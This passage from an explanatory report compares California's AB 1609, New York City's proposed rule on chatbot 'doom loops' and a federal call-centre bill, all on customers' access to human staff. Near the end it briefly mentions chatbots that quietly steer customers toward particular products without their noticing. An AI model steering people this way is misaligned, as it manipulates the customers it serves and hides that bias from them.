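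This is a good argument against the March version, which allowed only ten minutes on hold in total. It is weaker against the final law, which allows an hour, requires businesses only to make an effort, and doesn't limit the length of the conversation.

The Chamber also questioned whether the telephone is better for customers, since they may have to upload documents to prove who they are and firms that record calls store a lot of sensitive information. It warned that companies would need hundreds more call-centre workers and would pass the cost on to consumers, though it did not estimate the total. Legislators met several of its demands, including a lower fine for a first violation and an exemption for lines that serve only other businesses.

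California's banks and credit unions said in April that they would oppose the bill unless legislators amended it. In June the Senate committee listed both among the bill's opponents, despite the good-faith standard. Their customers would be among those who gain most from a working handoff, and a bank that already answers quickly would have little to change. But banks also face more fraud than most firms, so they have better reason to worry about hurried staff.

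Internet Works, which represents online companies, argued that offering a chatbot to even a few users could oblige a firm to provide human support to all its users, including those who pay nothing. It said companies might then drop useful AI tools and rely on help pages and forums. By the time the Senate committee considered the bill, the bill excluded free services and applied whether or not a firm had a chatbot, so removing the chatbot would not have exempted the firm. However, the 15-minute deadline doesn't apply to requests by email, web form or voicemail, so a company could still save money by directing more customers to a form.

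In *California bill would impose rigid limits on A.I. customer service chatbots* (2026), the Reason Foundation, a libertarian think tank, objected to the bill's five-minute limit. It argued that firms use chatbots partly to cope with busy periods, and that the bill would make them hire more people instead. It also noted that firms would not have to record how long customers waited, so the attorney general would have to prove repeated failures from complaints alone. The final law doesn't require such records either.

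The foundation would prefer a standard based on whether customers get their problems solved, by a person or a machine. This is closer to what most customers want and would not penalise a firm with an excellent bot. But somebody has to decide whether a problem has been solved, and the firm has most of the evidence. A company could appear to meet the standard by counting every abandoned chat as a success.

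### New York City's proposed rule

New York City's Department of Consumer and Worker Protection published its proposal on 20 October 2026, three weeks after AB 1609 became law. Mayor Zohran Mamdani's administration calls the rule the first of its kind in the country. Gold (2026), in *Mamdani takes on AI chatbot ‘doom loops’ in New York*, reported that the city could be the first place in the country to protect consumers from doom loops. The city may be the first to ban them directly, but California had already passed a law on reaching a person.

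Sundaram reports that the rule would apply to any company doing business in the city, wherever it is based. It would cover systems in which technology handles all or "substantially all" of the communication. A small mattress shop in Brooklyn would therefore have to comply, as would a bank with an old keyword bot or telephone menu. According to Ashurst Perkins Coie's *New York City proposes rules for automated customer service*, a firm would commit a deceptive trade practice if it didn't clearly tell consumers at the start that they were not dealing with a human.

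California has no equivalent to the ban on doom loops. Brinsa explains that a firm would break the rule if it promised customer service and then repeatedly and unreasonably sent people to menus that didn't address their problem, or gave them irrelevant or wrong answers. PayPal's assistant, with its repeated offers of a human, might well break the rule. Air Canada's chatbot probably would not, because it gave Moffatt one wrong answer and did not trap them in a loop.

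The proposal is more flexible about access to a person. If a firm offers no route to one, the city would presume it is breaking the rule, but the firm could try to prove otherwise. A suitable route would be a single step, such as pressing 0 or saying "agent", that puts the customer in line and gives an estimated wait. If nobody is available or the line is unreasonably long, the firm may offer one of seven alternatives, including an email address, a contact form, the hours when staff are available, and a callback with a stated timeframe.

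A New York customer who asks for a person could therefore be given an email address instead. This makes the rule affordable for a shop with three employees, but a large bank could use the same alternatives. The bank would presumably have to show that its line was unreasonably long, and doing so might embarrass it if the line was that long every day.

| | California's AB 1609 | New York City's proposal |
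|---|---|---|
| Firms covered | More than $500 million in annual revenue | Any doing business in the city |
| Route to a person | Simple request, then 15 minutes or an appointment | Single step, or an alternative if staff are unavailable or the line is too long |
| Repeated useless answers | No rule | Deceptive and unconscionable practice |
| Records of contacts | No rule | Firms must count certain contacts |
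| Penalties | Up to $5,000, then up to $10,000 | $525, then $1,050, then $3,500 |
| Status in late 2026 | In force from 1 January 2027 | Proposed |

The record-keeping rules would partly fill the gap that the Reason Foundation found in California's bill. Firms would have to count the contacts they resolved without a transfer and the contacts from customers who had used the system in the previous 72 hours. If the customer with the missing $180 contacted the bank four times in two days, the last three contacts would be counted as repeats. A manager or inspector could see whether a high deflection rate meant that the bot was solving problems or that people kept coming back, but the records still wouldn't show which customers gave up after one attempt.

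The fines are small for a big company. In the Javo trial, a conversation with human staff cost $3.40, so the highest fine, $3,500, equals the cost of about 1,000 conversations. A firm that saved money by employing too few people would have to expect many fines before it hired more.

But the department can do more than impose fines. It can demand documents and ask a court to order a firm to change a practice and pay restitution to consumers, according to WilmerHale's *Don't Try This in New York City* (2026). Restitution could return the $180, which a penalty under AB 1609 could not. The city needs a rule, WilmerHale explains, because the department currently can't challenge a business practice as unconscionable until it has completed a lengthy rulemaking process. A city bill introduced on 12 November would let it act faster.

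The department scheduled a public hearing for 19 November, and on 17 November WilmerHale still described the chatbot rule as proposed. The department's commissioner, Samuel Levine, said the start date would depend on how many comments came in, and that firms would then have a transition period. California's law will therefore almost certainly apply first. Levine hopes other cities and states will copy the New York rule.

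### A federal bill on call centres

In 2025 two US senators proposed a national rule. According to the Senate Judiciary Committee, their bill would require call-centre agents to immediately disclose their location or whether they are AI. Customers who reached an AI or a human abroad could then ask for a transfer to a call centre in the United States. The committee noted in June 2026 that federal efforts had not yet succeeded.

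The senators' proposal was partly about where call-centre jobs are. A customer might find an American employee easier to understand, but it matters more whether the employee can approve a refund.

### What a person can change

A right to reach a person reduces the firm's control over the exchange, because the bank can no longer keep a customer in a chat until they give up, at least during business hours. When a chatbot fails and hands the customer to a person, the firm has to pay an employee to sort out the problem instead of leaving the customer to spend time on it. This gives the firm a financial reason to improve the chatbot, which could also benefit customers who never ask for a person.

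The right to reach a human protects customers much less against hidden steering, because they ask for help only when they know something is wrong. The customer who bought vacuum cleaner B was satisfied with the advice, and most readers in the book experiment noticed no bias. Even if they had asked for a person, the shop could have told its employee to recommend the same products.

AB 1609 also doesn't limit what the firm learns. The bank keeps the chat transcript after the handoff and may add a recording of the call. The employee can use the transcript so the customer doesn't have to answer the same questions again, but AB 1609 doesn't restrict what else the bank may do with either record.

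Whether a customer gets a problem fixed also depends on what the employee is allowed to decide. Moffatt reached a human at Air Canada and still didn't get the refund. Brinsa would ask any company buying a support bot who is responsible for the problem once the customer gets past the automation, and whether that person can fix it. New York's required records would show that a customer reached a person but, Brinsa points out, not whether that person corrected the charge.

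Even an employee with little authority may recognise an unusual problem or notice that the firm's record is wrong. But if the firm measures employees mainly by how quickly they end calls, they will have little time to do either.

A stronger law could require the first employee a customer reaches to give them a case number and either decide the case or pass it to a named colleague who can. The Chamber's pension example is a good reason not to let every employee release money immediately. But a firm could take the time it needs to check an executor's documents and still tell the caller who is handling them.

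The bank could also give its chatbot more authority. If the bot could open a dispute and credit the $180 while staff investigated, the customer would probably not need a person. The bank would have to accept some fraud, which it could limit by capping the credit and checking the customer's history first.
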